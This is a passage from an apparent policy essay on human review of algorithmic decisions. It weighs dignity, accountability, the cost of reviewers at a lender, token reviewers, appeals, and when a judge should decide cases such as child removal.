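The economic comparisons treat reviewers as a way to catch errors, but people also want a human decision-maker for other reasons. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability. Green cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and an argument that justice in individual cases requires human judgement when ethics and context matter. A loan applicant whose income fell because she was caring for her dying father may want to explain this to someone who can take it into account, even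 if the lender's system predicts defaults more accurately than its officers do.

Such reasons can justify a duty that fails to break even in the model. Real review costs our lender 60 cents more per application than using no human reviewer. If applicants value having a person consider their case at more than 60 cents on average, the duty is worth its cost, even though the lender would not take it on voluntarily. Some people would object to putting any price on dignity and would require a human whatever the cost.

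A token reviewer provides none of these benefits and may do harm, since people are more likely to trust an AI system when they hear that a human is involved.

Applicants can also be heard without a person taking part in every first decision. Those who want a hearing can get one on appeal, provided it comes before the damage is done. Accountability can rest with someone other than the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. At the lender, that could be the executive who approved the scoring system.

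The case for having a human make the first decision is strongest when a mistake is hard to undo and the decision involves more than prediction, as when a court considers taking a child from its parents. Many people would want a judge to decide this even if an algorithm made fewer mistakes. A rule that reserves the decision for a judge can satisfy that preference, but only if the judge has time to hear the parents and is free to disagree with the algorithm.
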